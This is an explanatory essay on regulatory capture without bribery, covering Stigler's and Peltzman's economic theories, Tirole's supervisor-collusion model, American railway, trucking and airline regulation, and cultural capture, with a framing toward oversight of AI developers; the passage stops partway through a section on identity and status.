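# Regulatory capture without bribery, and the oversight of AI developers

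## What regulatory capture is and how it disables oversight

Regulatory capture is the repeated steering of regulation, in law or in practice, away from the public interest and towards the interests of the regulated industry. Economists and political scientists developed the idea from American industries such as railways, trucking and airlines, and policy writers now apply it to banks, oil drilling and the developers of artificial intelligence (AI). Its best-known theorist, the economist George Stigler, argued in 1971 that industries acquire regulation and run it for their own benefit. Capture in his sense usually meant more regulation, such as licences that keep new firms out of a market. Capture can also mean less regulation. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) call it "corrosive capture" when firms weaken the rules or their enforcement.

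The word suggests money changing hands, and sometimes money does. Scholars disagree about whether it has to.

### Three parties and four steps

Oversight involves three parties. The public, usually through a legislature, wants to control some risk. A company runs the activity that creates the risk. An oversight body checks the company on behalf of others, and may be a government agency, a public institute, an auditor or an outside evaluator. The legislature cannot do the checking itself because it deals with many subjects and has few technical staff, while the relevant facts are inside the company and change from month to month.

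Economists have put this arrangement into formal models. *Regulatory Capture* (Dal Bó, 2006), a review of the field, uses a three-tier hierarchy in which the parties hold unequal information. *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture* (De Chiara and Schwarz, 2023) gives a recent version. In each period of its model, a regulatory decision affects both the firm's payoff and social welfare. The right decision depends on a fact that changes over time, and a well-meaning policymaker must rely on an agency and its experts to discover it. The experts can sometimes find the evidence and hide it. To counter this, the policymaker can pay a bonus to experts who report evidence and ban experts from joining the firm afterwards.

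Both remedies suit an expert who knows the truth and has a reason to suppress it. A bonus helps much less when an honest expert sees nothing to report. The policymaker sees only the report, and cannot tell from "no problem found" whether the company is safe, the expert hid the evidence, or the expert honestly looked in the wrong place. The gap in knowledge is widest where technology moves fast. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) lists rapid innovation, unequal information and concentrated resources as conditions that favour capture, and gives digital platforms and AI tools as prime examples.

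An oversight body works in four steps: it sets a standard, observes what the company does, judges that conduct against the standard, and acts on the judgement. It can lose the ability to do any one of these and still keep its staff and publish annual reports.

Capture can weaken the standard that an overseer applies. Carpenter and Moss recount that in the 1990s and early 2000s two American banking regulators, the Office of Thrift Supervision and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, ruled that state mortgage laws did not apply to the federal thrifts and national banks they supervised. Examiners could check loan files as carefully as before, but they had fewer rules to check them against. Observation can fail less visibly. An inspector who gives a factory a week's notice of each visit will accurately report only how the factory looks on inspection days. Judgement can fail even when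 the overseer has full information. A bank examiner who has every figure she asks for may still find nothing wrong if she assesses them with the bank's own risk model, which assumes that house prices never fall across the whole country at once.

The classic text on failure to act is an 1892 letter by Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general. He advised a railway president not to seek repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal railway regulator. The courts had by then limited the Commission's functions. Olney wrote that it satisfied the popular demand for supervision, though that supervision was "almost entirely nominal", and that it would shield the railways from harsher laws. Generations of scholars have quoted the letter as proof of capture, but Carpenter and Moss warn against reading too much into it. It records one interested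 observer's prediction and is not direct evidence of how the Commission behaved. It does explain why a company might prefer a regulator with little power to none at all.

All four are control failures, meaning that the check still operates but no longer detects or stops what it exists to stop. Such a failure is harder for voters and journalists to see than a missing check, because the check still appears to work.

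### Regulators as part of the control system

Safety engineers reached a similar picture by studying why plants explode and ferries sink. Jens Rasmussen spent decades researching industrial risk at Risø National Laboratory in Denmark. His group began with control systems for hazardous plants. Accident records led them to study operators, and then the managers who set the operators' working conditions. They finally brought in legal experts, because safety regulation shapes what managers care about. *Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) arranges all of these in one hierarchy, with government at the top, then regulators and industry associations, then the company, its management and its staff, and the hazardous process at the bottom. Laws, rules and plans pass down through the levels, while logs, incident reports and safety reviews pass up.

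A regulator in this structure is a controller, much as a thermostat is. Rasmussen wants an analyst to establish each controller's objectives, its capability of control, what information it has about the actual state of the process, and whether that information is in a form it can compare with the objectives. These correspond closely to setting a standard, acting, observing and judging. The steps also limit one another, and Rasmussen is bluntest about observation, writing that "No control system will perform better than its measuring channel."

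He reports that the upper levels fell behind because American regulators typically needed six to ten years to develop adequate detailed rules, and technology changed faster than that. Lawmakers therefore turned to general duties, such as an employer's duty to provide a workplace free from recognised hazards, and left companies to work out the details. This keeps rules from becoming outdated, but it leaves part of the first step, setting the standard, to the company. Critics also worried that such duties were too loose to enforce.

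Rasmussen's clearest case of a whole control structure weakening is shipping. Drawing on accidents to supertankers and car ferries, he mapped the conflicts between the parties responsible for the safety of ships. In the depressed market of the 1980s, competition neutralised the insurers and the national administrations. Shipowners influenced the classification societies, which set and check technical standards for ships, and owners and societies co-operated without adequately informing legislators. The map shows each of the checking bodies adapting to commercial pressure, with no bribery involved.

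The same paper explains why nobody notices. Designers of hazardous systems use several layers of defence, so that if one fails another will hold. A breach in one layer therefore has no immediate, visible effect, and under steady pressure to save money the layers tend to decay together. Rasmussen concluded from court reports on Bhopal, Flixborough, Zeebrugge and Chernobyl that these accidents came from a systematic drift of whole organisations towards the edge of safe operation, rather than from independent failures that happened to coincide. A regulator is one of the layers, so if it stops catching hazards, the failure has no visible effect as long as the company's own checks catch the serious ones.

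Nancy Leveson, an American systems-safety engineer, treats an accident as a failure to enforce the constraints that keep a system safe, which can happen even when every part works as designed. In one of her examples, a computer at a chemical plant had just begun to increase the flow of cooling water to deal with a newly added catalyst when it received a warning of low oil in a gearbox. As instructed, it sounded an alarm and left all the controls as they were. The flow stayed low and the reactor overheated, although no component had failed. By analogy, a system of oversight could fail even if every inspector is honest and follows the manual.

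Systems safety alone does not distinguish capture from ordinary decay, because pressure on costs can weaken a check without biasing it in anyone's favour. It does show that a control can be lost even when investigators find no one to blame.

### Two checks that share their errors

Suppose, for illustration, that a technology has 1,000 serious hazards. The company checks for all of them and misses 10%. A regulator then checks for the same 1,000 and also misses 10%. If their errors are independent, the regulator catches 90 of the 100 hazards that the company missed, and 10 pass both checks.

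Now suppose that the regulator reuses the company's tests and assumptions in 80% of cases, spread evenly over the hazards. Of the 100 hazards that the company missed, the regulator misses the 80 in the reused cases because it runs the same tests. It checks the other 20 in its own way and misses 2. So 82 hazards pass without any bribery, about eight times as many as before. If *m* is the miss rate of each check and *r* is the share of reused cases, the number that pass is 1,000 × *m* × (*r* + (1 − *r*) × *m*).

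The regulator misses 100 hazards out of 1,000 in both versions, so a reviewer who scored it alone would give it the same 90% each time. But the number of hazards it catches that the company missed drops from 90 to 18, and 82 get past both. Greater skill hardly helps, since halving the regulator's miss rate in the cases it examines in its own way lowers that 82 only to 81. Keeping the old miss rate and cutting reuse from 80% to 70% lowers it to 73.

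The example makes reuse look somewhat too damaging, because a regulator who reruns a company's test may catch a slip in how the company ran it. Accounting for this would lower the figure somewhat. But assuming independence in the remaining cases makes the figure too low, because people who design a fresh test may have trained in the same places as the company's engineers and worry about the same things. *Both eyes open* (2023), a paper on markets for private AI regulators, observes that the people qualified to work in an industry are often the ones with the qualifications and contacts to work for its regulator, and that this can produce group-think about what the risks are. The paper offers this as a plausible mechanism but does not model or measure it.

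Carpenter and Moss distinguish weak capture, in which special interests reduce the benefit of regulation but leave it positive, from strong capture, in which the public would be better off with no regulation or a completely new regime. A small change in a company's behavior can turn weak capture into strong capture. Suppose a company misses 100 of 1,000 hazards and a regulator catches 18 of those 100. The regulator is still useful, because 82 hazards pass instead of 100. But if the company relaxes because a regulator is on duty, and its miss rate rises from 10% to a little over 12%, a regulator that still catches 18% of the misses will let more than 100 hazards pass.

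Systems-safety writers tend to rank duplicate checks low among remedies. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability* holds that the most effective measures remove a hazard or make it much rarer by other means, such as replacing a dangerous material with a harmless one. A legislature doesn't design or build the product, so it can often do little except require a second check, and it matters a great deal that this check is independent.

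### Three definitions

Whether the regulator in this example is captured depends on the definition. *Law Proofing the Future* quotes a very broad one from Dal Bó, who counts any process by which special interests "affect state intervention in any of its forms". Carpenter and Moss have a much stricter definition, which requires regulation to shift consistently or repeatedly away from the public interest and towards the industry's "by the intent and action of the industry itself".

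A third definition of capture depends only on the outcome of regulation, not on how it came about. Li (2023) remarks in *Regulatory capture's third face of power* that people casually use the term for any situation in which regulations benefit the regulated industry and not the public. *Brainrot* (2026), a paper on neglected risks of AI, uses a similar definition, in which capture occurs when regulators advance the interests of the industry, or of other special interests, instead of the general public interest.

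| Definition | Must the industry cause the result? | Must it intend the result? | Must the public lose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dal Bó | Yes, in that special interests must "affect" what the state does | Not stated | Not stated |
| Carpenter and Moss | Yes, by its own action | Yes | Yes |
| Outcome only (*Brainrot*) | No | No | Yes |

The regulator might have got the company's tests in one of two ways. In the first, the company offers them for free, knowing where they are weak and hoping that the regulator will not build its own. If this happens repeatedly and hazards get through, it is capture under all three definitions. In the second, an overworked official copies the tests from a report that the company published for its customers, and the company never hears of it. The same 82 hazards get through. This is still capture under the outcome-only definition, but not under Carpenter and Moss's.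 Dal Bó's wording could be read either way, since the company's work has certainly affected the regulator's, though the company pressed for nothing.

Defining capture by outcomes alone focuses on what the public cares about, but it makes capture too easy to diagnose. The economist Roger Noll, whom Carpenter and Moss quote, noted that all regulation redistributes income, so anyone who looks for winners is almost certain to find some. An industry can also gain from a rule through a mistake or a coincidence, or because a rule that serves the public happens to serve the industry as well. Requiring intent excludes these cases, but it also misses real capture that left no trace of a plan. Carpenter and Moss accept that drawback because they think over-diagnosis is the more common error.

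Writers mix these definitions. *Regulation and NLP (RegNLP)* (2023), a paper on the regulation of language models, cites Carpenter and Moss for a definition that leaves out their condition of intent. Two people can therefore agree that an AI regulator "is captured" and cite the same book, but mean different things.

Whether an industry caused regulatory capture is a separate question from whether anyone paid for it. Tai's *Regulatory Capture and Quality* models capture as costly action by the industry that changes the regulator's preferences, separately from any change in the regulator's incentives or information. In this model, the industry causes the capture, but the regulator gains nothing by giving way.

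### Bribery, lobbying, incompetence and lack of funds

Bribery is one route to capture, but not the only one. Baxter's *Understanding Regulatory Capture*, a chapter on American financial regulation, describes a range from bribed officials to regulators and executives who share backgrounds, philosophies and an understanding of markets, and who talk mostly to each other. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also grants that capture need not be corrupt, in arguing against a central government regulator for AI. Bribery can also occur without capture. An inspector who takes money once to pass a faulty boiler has committed a crime, but has not steered regulation repeatedly, as capture requires.

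Lobbying is an attempt to influence regulators that may or may not result in capture. Many attempts fail, and some improve the rules, because companies know things that regulators need to know. In Tai's model, some of the industry's activities both shift the regulator's preferences and produce information that improves regulation, so the prospect of capturing the regulator can induce the industry to reveal more. Capture can also happen without lobbying. ProMarket, a publication on competition and regulation, reports research by Nicholas Short, Sophie Hill and Jacob Brown on "ideological capture" in antitrust policy, in which experts define the goals and values that regulators may consider.

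An incompetent regulator makes mistakes in both directions, banning safe products as well as approving dangerous ones. Mistakes that consistently favour the industry need another explanation. Underfunding is harder to distinguish from capture. An agency that can afford to visit only one plant in fifty will miss a great deal without favouring anybody. But Baxter argues that the fewer resources regulators have, the more they must depend on the industry they supervise, a trade-off he calls obvious and inevitable. An agency that at first merely lacks money can therefore end up relying on the company's own tests.

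People also use "capture" as an accusation. Baxter compares it to losing boxers' complaint that they were robbed, which they make whether or not the decision was right. Some agencies have a legal duty to help their industry. Congress founded the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency in 1863 to create and spread a system of national banks, so an official there who promotes national banks is carrying out that duty. Anyone who alleges capture therefore needs a public-interest baseline (a stated account of what the regulator should have done), and reasonable people will dispute that account too.

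Materialist capture appeals to a regulator's material interests through bribes, donations, future jobs, budgets or votes. The harder cases involve no such reward. In cultural capture, a regulator sincerely comes to see matters as the industry does, through shared identity, regard for status and social ties. In dependence, a regulator may keep its own opinions but still need information, staff, money or access that the company controls. *Cultural capture among regulators* (2025), a systematic review of 39 studies, starts from the premise that social processes are usually a greater threat than bribery in established democracies. If so, laws against corruption don't address most of the problem. But colleagues in any technical field agree about many things because those things are true, and every inspector depends on the inspected company for access. Can agreement or dependence, without payment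 or personal gain, be enough to turn a regulator away from the public it serves?

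## The view that industries buy their regulators

Economists of the public-choice school, who assume that politicians and officials pursue their own interests much as buyers and sellers do, have usually looked for a payment to explain regulatory capture. They start by asking why a democratic legislature would favour an industry when consumers have far more votes.

In 1965 the American economist Mancur Olson supplied the answer that most of them still use. A small group with much at stake organises more easily than a large group whose members each have little at stake. In *The theory of economic regulation*, the 1971 article on which this view rests, Stigler estimated that the American oil import quotas of the 1960s, for example, cost the public $5 billion a year or more. Spread over roughly 200 million people, that comes to about $25 each a year. A driver who spent a weekend studying the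 quotas and writing to Congress would lose more than she could hope to save, and she would get the saving anyway if other people did the work. Stigler reckoned that $2.5 billion a year in cash would have pleased the industry as much as the quotas did. If, for illustration, a hundred companies had shared that sum equally, each would have had $25 million a year at stake. Any one of them could have paid for a serious lobbying campaign alone and still profited.

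Consumers' ignorance adds to the producers' advantage. Anthony Downs argued in 1957 that voters stay "rationally ignorant" of most policies because learning about them isn't worth the effort. Sam Peltzman, a Chicago economist who developed Stigler's theory further, explains in Chicago Booth Review (1993) that Stigler combined this idea with the producers' greater ability to organise. Producers know what to ask for and can work together to get it, while consumers can usually do neither. Other scholars had already noticed that agencies come to favour the industries they regulate. Marver Bernstein, for example, described a life cycle of regulatory agencies in 1955. Stigler also explained why self-interested people on both sides would keep the arrangement going.

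### What an industry gets and what it pays

Only the state can lawfully force people to pay money or stop them from trading, and Stigler listed four ways an industry can profit from that power. It can ask for a subsidy. Domestic airlines, for example, received $1.5 billion in "air mail" payments up to 1968, whether or not they carried mail. It can ask the state to keep out new competitors through licences or quotas. It can ask the state to suppress substitutes for its product or support complements to it, which is why butter producers want margarine suppressed and airlines support federal spending on airports. Finally, it can ask for legally fixed prices, which a large group of firms would find hard to maintain by private agreement.

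A cash subsidy attracts new firms to an industry, and they take a share of the money. Stigler therefore predicted that any industry with enough political power would try to control entry. He explained the oil quotas the same way. They cost the public about twice as much as a cash payment that refiners would have valued equally, but refiners who already held quotas did not have to share them with newcomers.

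Politics also limits what an industry can get. Small firms have votes and sympathy out of proportion to their output. Under the original oil import quotas, the smallest refineries could import 11.4% of the oil they processed each day, against 3.8% for the largest. Hearings and delays cost money, and outsiders can take part in the proceedings, as towns do when a railway wants to close an unprofitable line.

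In return, the industry supplies the votes and resources a political party needs. It can donate to campaigns, lend executives to run fund-raising committees, give jobs to party workers and pay to persuade the public. If a representative turns down ten large industries, each will work to elect someone more obliging, while the voters she saved from ten small costs will barely notice.

Economists had complained for years that the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC), which by then regulated trucks as well, favoured the railways. Stigler thought this complaint made as little sense as criticising a grocery chain for selling groceries. He argued that lecturing the commissioners would achieve nothing, and that reformers would have to change the Commission's political support and stop rewarding commissioners for their services to the carriers. His account gives little weight to what the commissioners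 sincerely believe.

### Truck weights and licences

Stigler tested the theory on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in 1932–33. Trucks had begun to take freight from the railways, mostly on short hauls, and farmers owned nearly a million trucks. If interests determined the rules, states with many farm trucks should have allowed heavier vehicles. So should states where the average rail haul was long, because trucks threatened the railways less there. He added the quality of the roads to represent the public's concern about damage to highways. For four-wheel trucks in 48 states he estimated:

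weight limit = 12.28 + 0.0336 × farm trucks + 0.0287 × rail haul + 0.2641 × good roads

The limit is measured in thousands of pounds, farm trucks per 1,000 agricultural workers, average rail haul in miles, and good roads as a percentage of the state's highways. An extra 100 farm trucks per 1,000 workers was associated with a limit about 3,400 pounds higher, and an extra 100 miles of average rail haul with a limit about 2,900 pounds higher. Together, the three variables accounted for half of the variation between states (R² = 0.502).

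For six-wheel trucks in 46 states, the three coefficients were 0.0437, 0.0788 and 0.2528, and R² fell to 0.243. Stigler described all three variables as statistically significant, but the coefficient on roads here is only 1.15 times its standard error, and researchers usually require about twice. The estimate is nearly as large as the one for four-wheel trucks, so the data were most likely too noisy to estimate it precisely.

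A public-interest theory can explain the same numbers. Daniel Carpenter, co-editor of *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, proposed one, which Carrigan and Coglianese describe in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*. Sparsely populated states have long rail hauls because goods must travel further to reach customers. Heavy trucks also endanger fewer people there. A legislature that cared only about safety would therefore allow heavier trucks in the same states as a legislature that served the railways. Stigler's equation does not include population density, so it cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

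Stigler mentions in passing that Texas and Louisiana limited a truck to a payload of 7,000 pounds if it served two or more railway stations, and so competed with the railway, but allowed 14,000 pounds if it served only one. A heavy load wears out the road equally in both cases, so road wear doesn't explain the difference. Two states are too few to establish a general theory, but this rule is better evidence of railway influence than the regression across 48 states.

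His results on occupational licensing were weaker, as he admitted. For eleven occupations, from barbers to lawyers, he tried to predict the year in which each state first required a licence. He expected earlier licensing where the occupation was larger and more concentrated in cities, because it would have more votes and could organise more easily. Nine of the 22 coefficients were statistically significant, all in the expected direction, but R² ranged from 0.007 for embalmers to 0.329 for veterinarians. The data were also crude, since he counted each state's barbers in 1930 although 14 states had licensed barbers by 1910. Carrigan and Coglianese offer another public-interest explanation for the licensing pattern. They suggest that states may have licensed an occupation first where the most customers needed protection from bad practitioners.

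One of the results that first turned economists against the benign view of regulation also contained a mistake. In 1962 Stigler and Claire Friedland compared electricity prices in American states with and without regulation in the early 1920s and found a gap of less than 5%, which economists took as a sign that the regulators had failed. When Peltzman repeated the main calculations with Friedland's original data, as he recounts in Chicago Booth Review, he found that a coding error had led them to greatly understate the effect. With the error corrected, regulation appears to have lowered prices by about a quarter, though that estimate is also statistically weak and does not prove that the regulators succeeded.

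Carpenter's deeper complaint is that Stigler inferred motives from results. Stigler wrote in 1975 that "the truly intended effects should be deduced from the actual effects" of a policy, which Carpenter calls a logical error in ProMarket (2021). An impartial drug regulator has more data on a company that has submitted many medicines than on a newcomer, so she is less uncertain about the older company's next product and may reasonably approve it sooner. Established companies then gain a lasting advantage that nobody bought or designed. Carpenter and his colleagues found that this model fitted the behaviour of the US Food and Drug Administration far better than Stigler's did. He adds that the drug companies with most to gain from the federal laws of 1938 and 1962 fought hard against both.

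An industry that opposes a law may still come to dominate the agency that administers it. In his contribution to ProMarket, Peltzman concedes that industries often, and perhaps mainly, resist new regulation, and he counts this against Stigler's claim that they acquire it. But he argues in Stigler's defence that once an agency exists, the industry will always be there to press its case, while any other group must organise and apply pressure to get a hearing.

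### Why capture stops short of a monopoly

Peltzman had already made the theory less absolute in 1976. In his model, as Carrigan and Coglianese describe it, a rational regulator faces demands from consumers as well as the industry, and looks for the decision that brings the most political support overall.

When a regulator raises an industry's price, the extra profit wins support from producers, but the higher price loses support from consumers. The regulator raises the price until a further increase would lose as much support as it gained. If the regulator needs any support from consumers, this price is lower than the one a monopolist would choose. Profit peaks at the monopolist's price, so setting the price slightly lower reduces profit very little and still saves consumers money.

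A hypothetical example shows how far below the monopoly price a regulator that favours the industry might still set the price. Suppose customers buy 100 − *p* units at price *p*, and each unit costs 20 to make. Competition would push the price down to 20, while a monopolist would charge 60 and earn 1,600. If a dollar of profit brings the regulator three times as much support as a dollar of benefit to consumers, the price that maximises support is 52. Compared with the monopoly price, it lowers the industry's profit by only 64 and makes consumers 352 better off. Even if the ratio were ten to one, the regulator would choose a price of about 58.

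An agency can therefore rule against its industry often and still be partly captured, so listing the times it was strict does not answer the charge of capture. But the model makes the charge harder to test, because almost any price between 20 and 60 is consistent with some degree of industry influence. A critic has to measure that influence separately and cannot infer it from the price.

### Paying a supervisor to hide evidence

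Stigler wrote about "the state" as if legislators and regulators were a single seller of regulation. But a legislature may sincerely want to control an industry while its own agency colludes with that industry. Jean Tirole modelled this problem in a 1986 paper on collusion within organisations, and he and Jean-Jacques Laffont applied the model to regulatory agencies in 1991.

A supervisor can find evidence about a firm and hide it, as in De Chiara and Schwarz's later model. Here the evidence might prove that the firm's costs are low and that it could manage with a lower regulated price. If the legislature sees the proof, it cuts the price and the firm loses its extra profit. The firm will therefore pay the supervisor up to that amount to keep quiet.

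Suppose concealment is worth 100 to the firm. The supervisor does not get the full value of what the firm spends on her. A secret payment carries a risk of prison, and a legal favour, such as the promise of a job in three years, may be worth less to her than it costs the firm. If each unit the firm pays is worth half a unit to her, the largest bribe the firm would offer is worth 50 to her. The legislature can defeat it by promising her a reward of 50 for disclosing the evidence, or in practice slightly more, because at exactly 50 she is indifferent. In general, the reward must be at least *k* × *S*, where *S* is the firm's stake in concealment and *k* is what one unit of the firm's money is worth to the supervisor.

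The legislature pays the regulator only when she produces evidence, so if she finds some in one case out of five, a reward of 50 costs an average of 10 per case. The required reward falls if either *k* or the firm's stake falls. Banning her from later working for the firm removes one of the firm's best ways of paying her. If that cuts *k* from 0.5 to 0.2, a reward of 20 is enough. If *k* stays at 0.5 but a change in the pricing rules reduces the firm's stake from 100 to 60, the required reward is 30. In De Chiara and Schwarz's model, for instance, the bonus raises the reward and the employment ban lowers *k*.

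All this is harder in practice. If the unit is a million dollars, the legislature has to offer an inspector $50 million, and no civil service pays its inspectors on that scale. But the firm would also struggle to deliver so large a sum without attracting notice, so *k* would probably fall as the stakes rose. The model's logic is more convincing than its particular numbers, because an official on a fixed salary, who earns nothing extra for finding a problem and may lose a future job by reporting it, has a reason not to find one.

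### The Interstate Commerce Commission

Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1887. In the traditional account, which *A New Economic Theory of Regulation* summarises before offering a different one, Congress wanted to protect the railways' customers, chiefly farmers and small businesses. Crandall (1986), in *Economic Rents as a Barrier to Deregulation*, says instead that the railways won partial government enforcement of their cartels. Both accounts could be partly right, since one law can please several groups.

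The extension of the ICC's powers to trucking is a clearer case. Federal regulation of trucks began in 1935, after what the economist Thomas Gale Moore describes as a long campaign by state regulators, the ICC itself and the railways to restrain competition from trucks. Interstate trucking companies then needed a certificate from the Commission. Stigler's figures show that the number of interstate motor carriers fell by about a quarter between 1944 and 1959, from 21,044 to 15,923, although companies filed nearly 43,000 applications for new certificates in that time. Truck freight grew enormously over the same period. Stigler could find no respectable economic argument for keeping new truckers out, since a small trucking firm can operate about as cheaply as a large one.

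*An Economic Assessment of Surface Freight Transportation Deregulation* (Rose, 1988) reports that the number of interstate trucking firms declined gradually for four decades and then rose sharply from 16,000 after the reforms of the late 1970s and early 1980s. The decline alone does not prove that the regulator kept anyone out, because mergers and bankruptcies would have the same effect, even in an unregulated industry. But since the number rose once the rules changed, many people had evidently wanted to enter the business and been unable to.

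The railways had pressed for the controls in 1935, but by 1970 they were no longer profiting from them. The Penn Central, the largest American railway by revenue, was bankrupt, and others were close to it. Peltzman, who was then working on transport reform for President Nixon's Council of Economic Advisers, recalls in ProMarket that the main beneficiaries of regulation were by that time the truckers and their unionised workers. This is hard to reconcile with a theory in which an industry acquires regulation and runs it for its own benefit, but it fits Peltzman's version, in which regulators respond to whichever groups can offer the most support at the moment.

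### The Civil Aeronautics Board

The Civil Aeronautics Board (CAB) controlled fares and routes on American airlines from 1938, and an airline needed its permission to fly between states. Stigler noted in 1971 that the Board had not allowed any new trunk line (a major long-distance airline) since its creation. Over those 33 years, air travel had grown from a luxury into a large industry.

Reason's *Freedom in the Skies 1979–1989*, a retrospective from a libertarian magazine critical of the Board, says that the CAB saw its job as stabilising the industry. The Board forbade discount fares, raised fares when the airlines were short of money, and allowed just enough new service to keep frustrated entrepreneurs and passengers from complaining. Peltzman's model predicts this last practice, because a regulator who concedes a little to consumers can protect the airlines for longer.

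This protection did not make the airlines rich. Crandall cites research that found no large monopoly profits before deregulation in 1978. The airlines could not compete on fares, and they let their costs rise. A Cato Institute paper reports that before 1978 they sold only 51 to 56% of their seats, and Crandall finds that regulation had let unionised staff bargain for higher wages and easier working rules. By 1980 average fares in the hundred largest markets were 13% below what the CAB's own formula would have allowed. Passengers had been paying more for empty seats and high costs than for profits. Someone who looks for capture in an industry's profits may therefore miss it, even where the public is paying heavily for it.

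### Deregulation and the replies to it

The deregulation of 1977 to 1980 is hard to explain if industries buy regulation and regulators sell it. Congress deregulated air cargo in 1977 and passenger airlines in 1978 (TR News, 2018), and the CAB was due to close at the end of 1984. According to the Cato Institute, two laws of 1980, the Motor Carrier Act and the Staggers Rail Act, greatly reduced the ICC's control over trucks and railways. In these industries, a scattered public prevailed over compact groups that had been protected at its expense for decades.

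Gerald Ford was on both sides of the fight over trucking deregulation. Peltzman writes in ProMarket that in 1971 Ford, then the Republican leader in the House of Representatives, summoned the Nixon administration's reformers to a meeting in the White House. He told them that most of the 435 House members had a few truckers and a branch of the Teamsters, the truck drivers' union, in their districts, and that the lobbying had frightened many of them. The railways and the companies that shipped goods stood to gain from reform, but they hardly lobbied. The administration dropped the plan. In 1975 Ford, by then president, told an economic adviser that he wanted a deregulation bill on his desk within 18 months. Within five years Congress had enacted everything on the 1971 agenda.

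Peltzman first took up the problem at length in *The Economic Theory of Regulation after a Decade of Deregulation* (1989), which reassessed the theory in light of that decade. He later argued in ProMarket that established interests defend existing rules because they have spent years learning to work with them, but that this defence fails when the rules become too great a political burden. By the mid-1970s, inflation had made falling prices in any large sector politically valuable. The government had also taken over the Penn Central, whose losses were costing Congress several billion dollars. Once Congress tired of paying, it had little choice but to let the railways shrink and compete. Politicians in this account still follow their own interests, but serving the truckers now did them more political harm than before.

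The reply is plausible, though Peltzman devised it after he knew the outcome. He grants that economists still lack a good theory of when regulation begins and ends. A theory that can use political advantage to explain both a cartel's survival and its abolition needs a way to predict which will happen.

Crandall argues that Congress removes protection from industries that have little left to lose by it. In the 1970s trucking permits were worth only 15 to 20% of the industry's revenues, and he estimates that deregulation took perhaps $400 million from the owners of trucking companies and almost nothing from the owners of airlines. By contrast, Congress left television broadcasting alone, where government limits on the number of stations had made the licences worth more than it would have cost to replace the industry's physical assets. It also strengthened the shipping cartel.

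His argument does not easily explain why the workers lost. The ICC predicted in 1980 that deregulation would cut truckers' wages by 21% in five years, and Congress passed the law anyway. Between 1980 and 1984 hourly earnings in trucking rose by 13.9%, compared with 25.1% across private industry outside farming. The Teamsters were well organised and had a great deal at stake, so by his argument they should have won. Crandall suggests that American unions had passed their peak and that the Teamsters had few allies in the labour movement. That may be true, but the Teamsters' lobbying had stopped reform in 1971.

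The rival explanation is that Congress listened to arguments. Noll (2016), in *The Economics and Politics of the Slowdown in Regulatory Reform*, writes that the changes of the late 1970s rested in large measure on economic research. Crandall reports that the legal scholar Stephen Breyer credited public-spirited members of Congress and their staffs, while the political scientists Martha Derthick and Paul Quirk stressed the influence of economists. Crandall doubts that expert testimony could have moved Congress so suddenly, and the dates partly support him. Economists had been publishing studies against transport regulation since the 1950s, and President Kennedy asked Congress for freight reform in 1962, but according to a Cato Institute account, the industry's power held up progress for more than a decade. Research alone did not defeat the truckers, but it meant that a worked-out alternative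 was ready when inflation and the railway losses made the old system costly. A theory based only on interests leaves out this contribution.

In the same decade, Congress passed major laws on clean air, clean water and workplace safety, many of them over industry's objections. Peltzman readily admits that the theory has no role for public-interest groups such as Greenpeace and the Sierra Club, according to ProMarket's introduction to a collection of essays on Stigler.

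### Payments within the law

Few of the payments described in this literature are crimes. Stigler suggested that so many American politicians are lawyers because everyone employs lawyers. A company can reward a congressman who is a lawyer by sending legal work to his firm, but it would have to bribe one who is a doctor. He expected legislators to have links with banks and insurers for the same reason, since most businesses need a bank and an insurance policy. He did not test these conjectures. Peltzman adds jobs after politics as another form of payment, and researchers now study the effect of such jobs on regulators as a subject in itself.

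A reward of this kind needs no agreement. A congressman may notice that helpful colleagues prosper after they retire, and the company may never mention his vote. Police and prosecutors would find nothing to investigate. The public-choice view therefore covers much more than bribery, and the fact that most regulators are honest in the ordinary sense does not count against it.

But the theory needs a limit on what counts as payment. If a regulator's pleasure in being respected by bankers counts, then capture without payment is impossible by definition, and no evidence could contradict the theory. The theory is testable only if payment means something that an outsider could in principle observe and take away, such as a donation, a contract, a job or a budget. Tirole's remedy needs the same limit, because a legislature can outbid a job offer but has no obvious way to outbid an official's respect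 for the people she regulates.

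## The view that a shared outlook is enough

Sixteen years before Stigler's article, the American political scientist Marver Bernstein described agencies that came to protect their industries without selling them anything. His *Regulating Business by Independent Commission* (1955) divides the life of a regulatory commission into four stages. In gestation, people who suffer from an industry's practices press for a law, often for decades. In youth, the agency is zealous but inexperienced, and it faces well-organised opponents just as its supporters, having won their law, turn to other things. In maturity, its staff stop fighting the industry and settle into routine. They deal with the industry more than with anyone else, and come to think of themselves as its managers more than its police. In old age, they defend existing arrangements, and the industry with them, until a scandal or an emergency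 brings the reformers back.

In Bernstein's account, a mature agency loses its political allies and its officials change their outlook. Weingast (1978), in a thesis at the California Institute of Technology, built a model from politics alone. In his model, producers dominate an agency once voters stop rewarding politicians for attending to the issue, and a captured agency can recover when voters take an interest again, whatever its age. The airline reforms of 1978 fit this model better than Bernstein's account, because the Civil Aeronautics Board was already forty years old when inflation made fares a popular cause.

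Bernstein's other idea, the change of outlook, does not depend on a loss of votes. In a later article, *The Regulatory Process*, he saw this change in agencies that protect health and safety. No firm wants to build an unsafe nuclear reactor or sell an unsafe vaccine, so the agency's idea of the public interest and the firm's idea of its business interest become similar. He added that when the technology is untested and changing fast, the line between regulating an industry and promoting it may disappear. The agreement between firm and agency is real but incomplete. Both can dread an accident and still disagree about how much to spend on preventing one, since the firm rarely bears all the resulting losses. In the same article he complained that scholars had hardly studied how agencies make policy. The complaint also applies to his own account of the agency life cycle, which described what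 happens to officials over the years but had little evidence about why.

### Identity, status and relationships

James Kwak, a law professor at the University of Connecticut, offers a psychological explanation in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (2014), a chapter of Carpenter and Moss's book. He argues that regulators more readily adopt a position when it comes from people they regard as their own kind, people of higher status, or people in their social circle. A bank's lawyer may be all three to an agency official if they went to the same law school, the lawyer earns several times as much, and their children are classmates. Each of these influences can also work alone. An official who thinks of herself as a civil servant and distrusts banks may still find it awkward to rule against someone she meets every week at the school gate.

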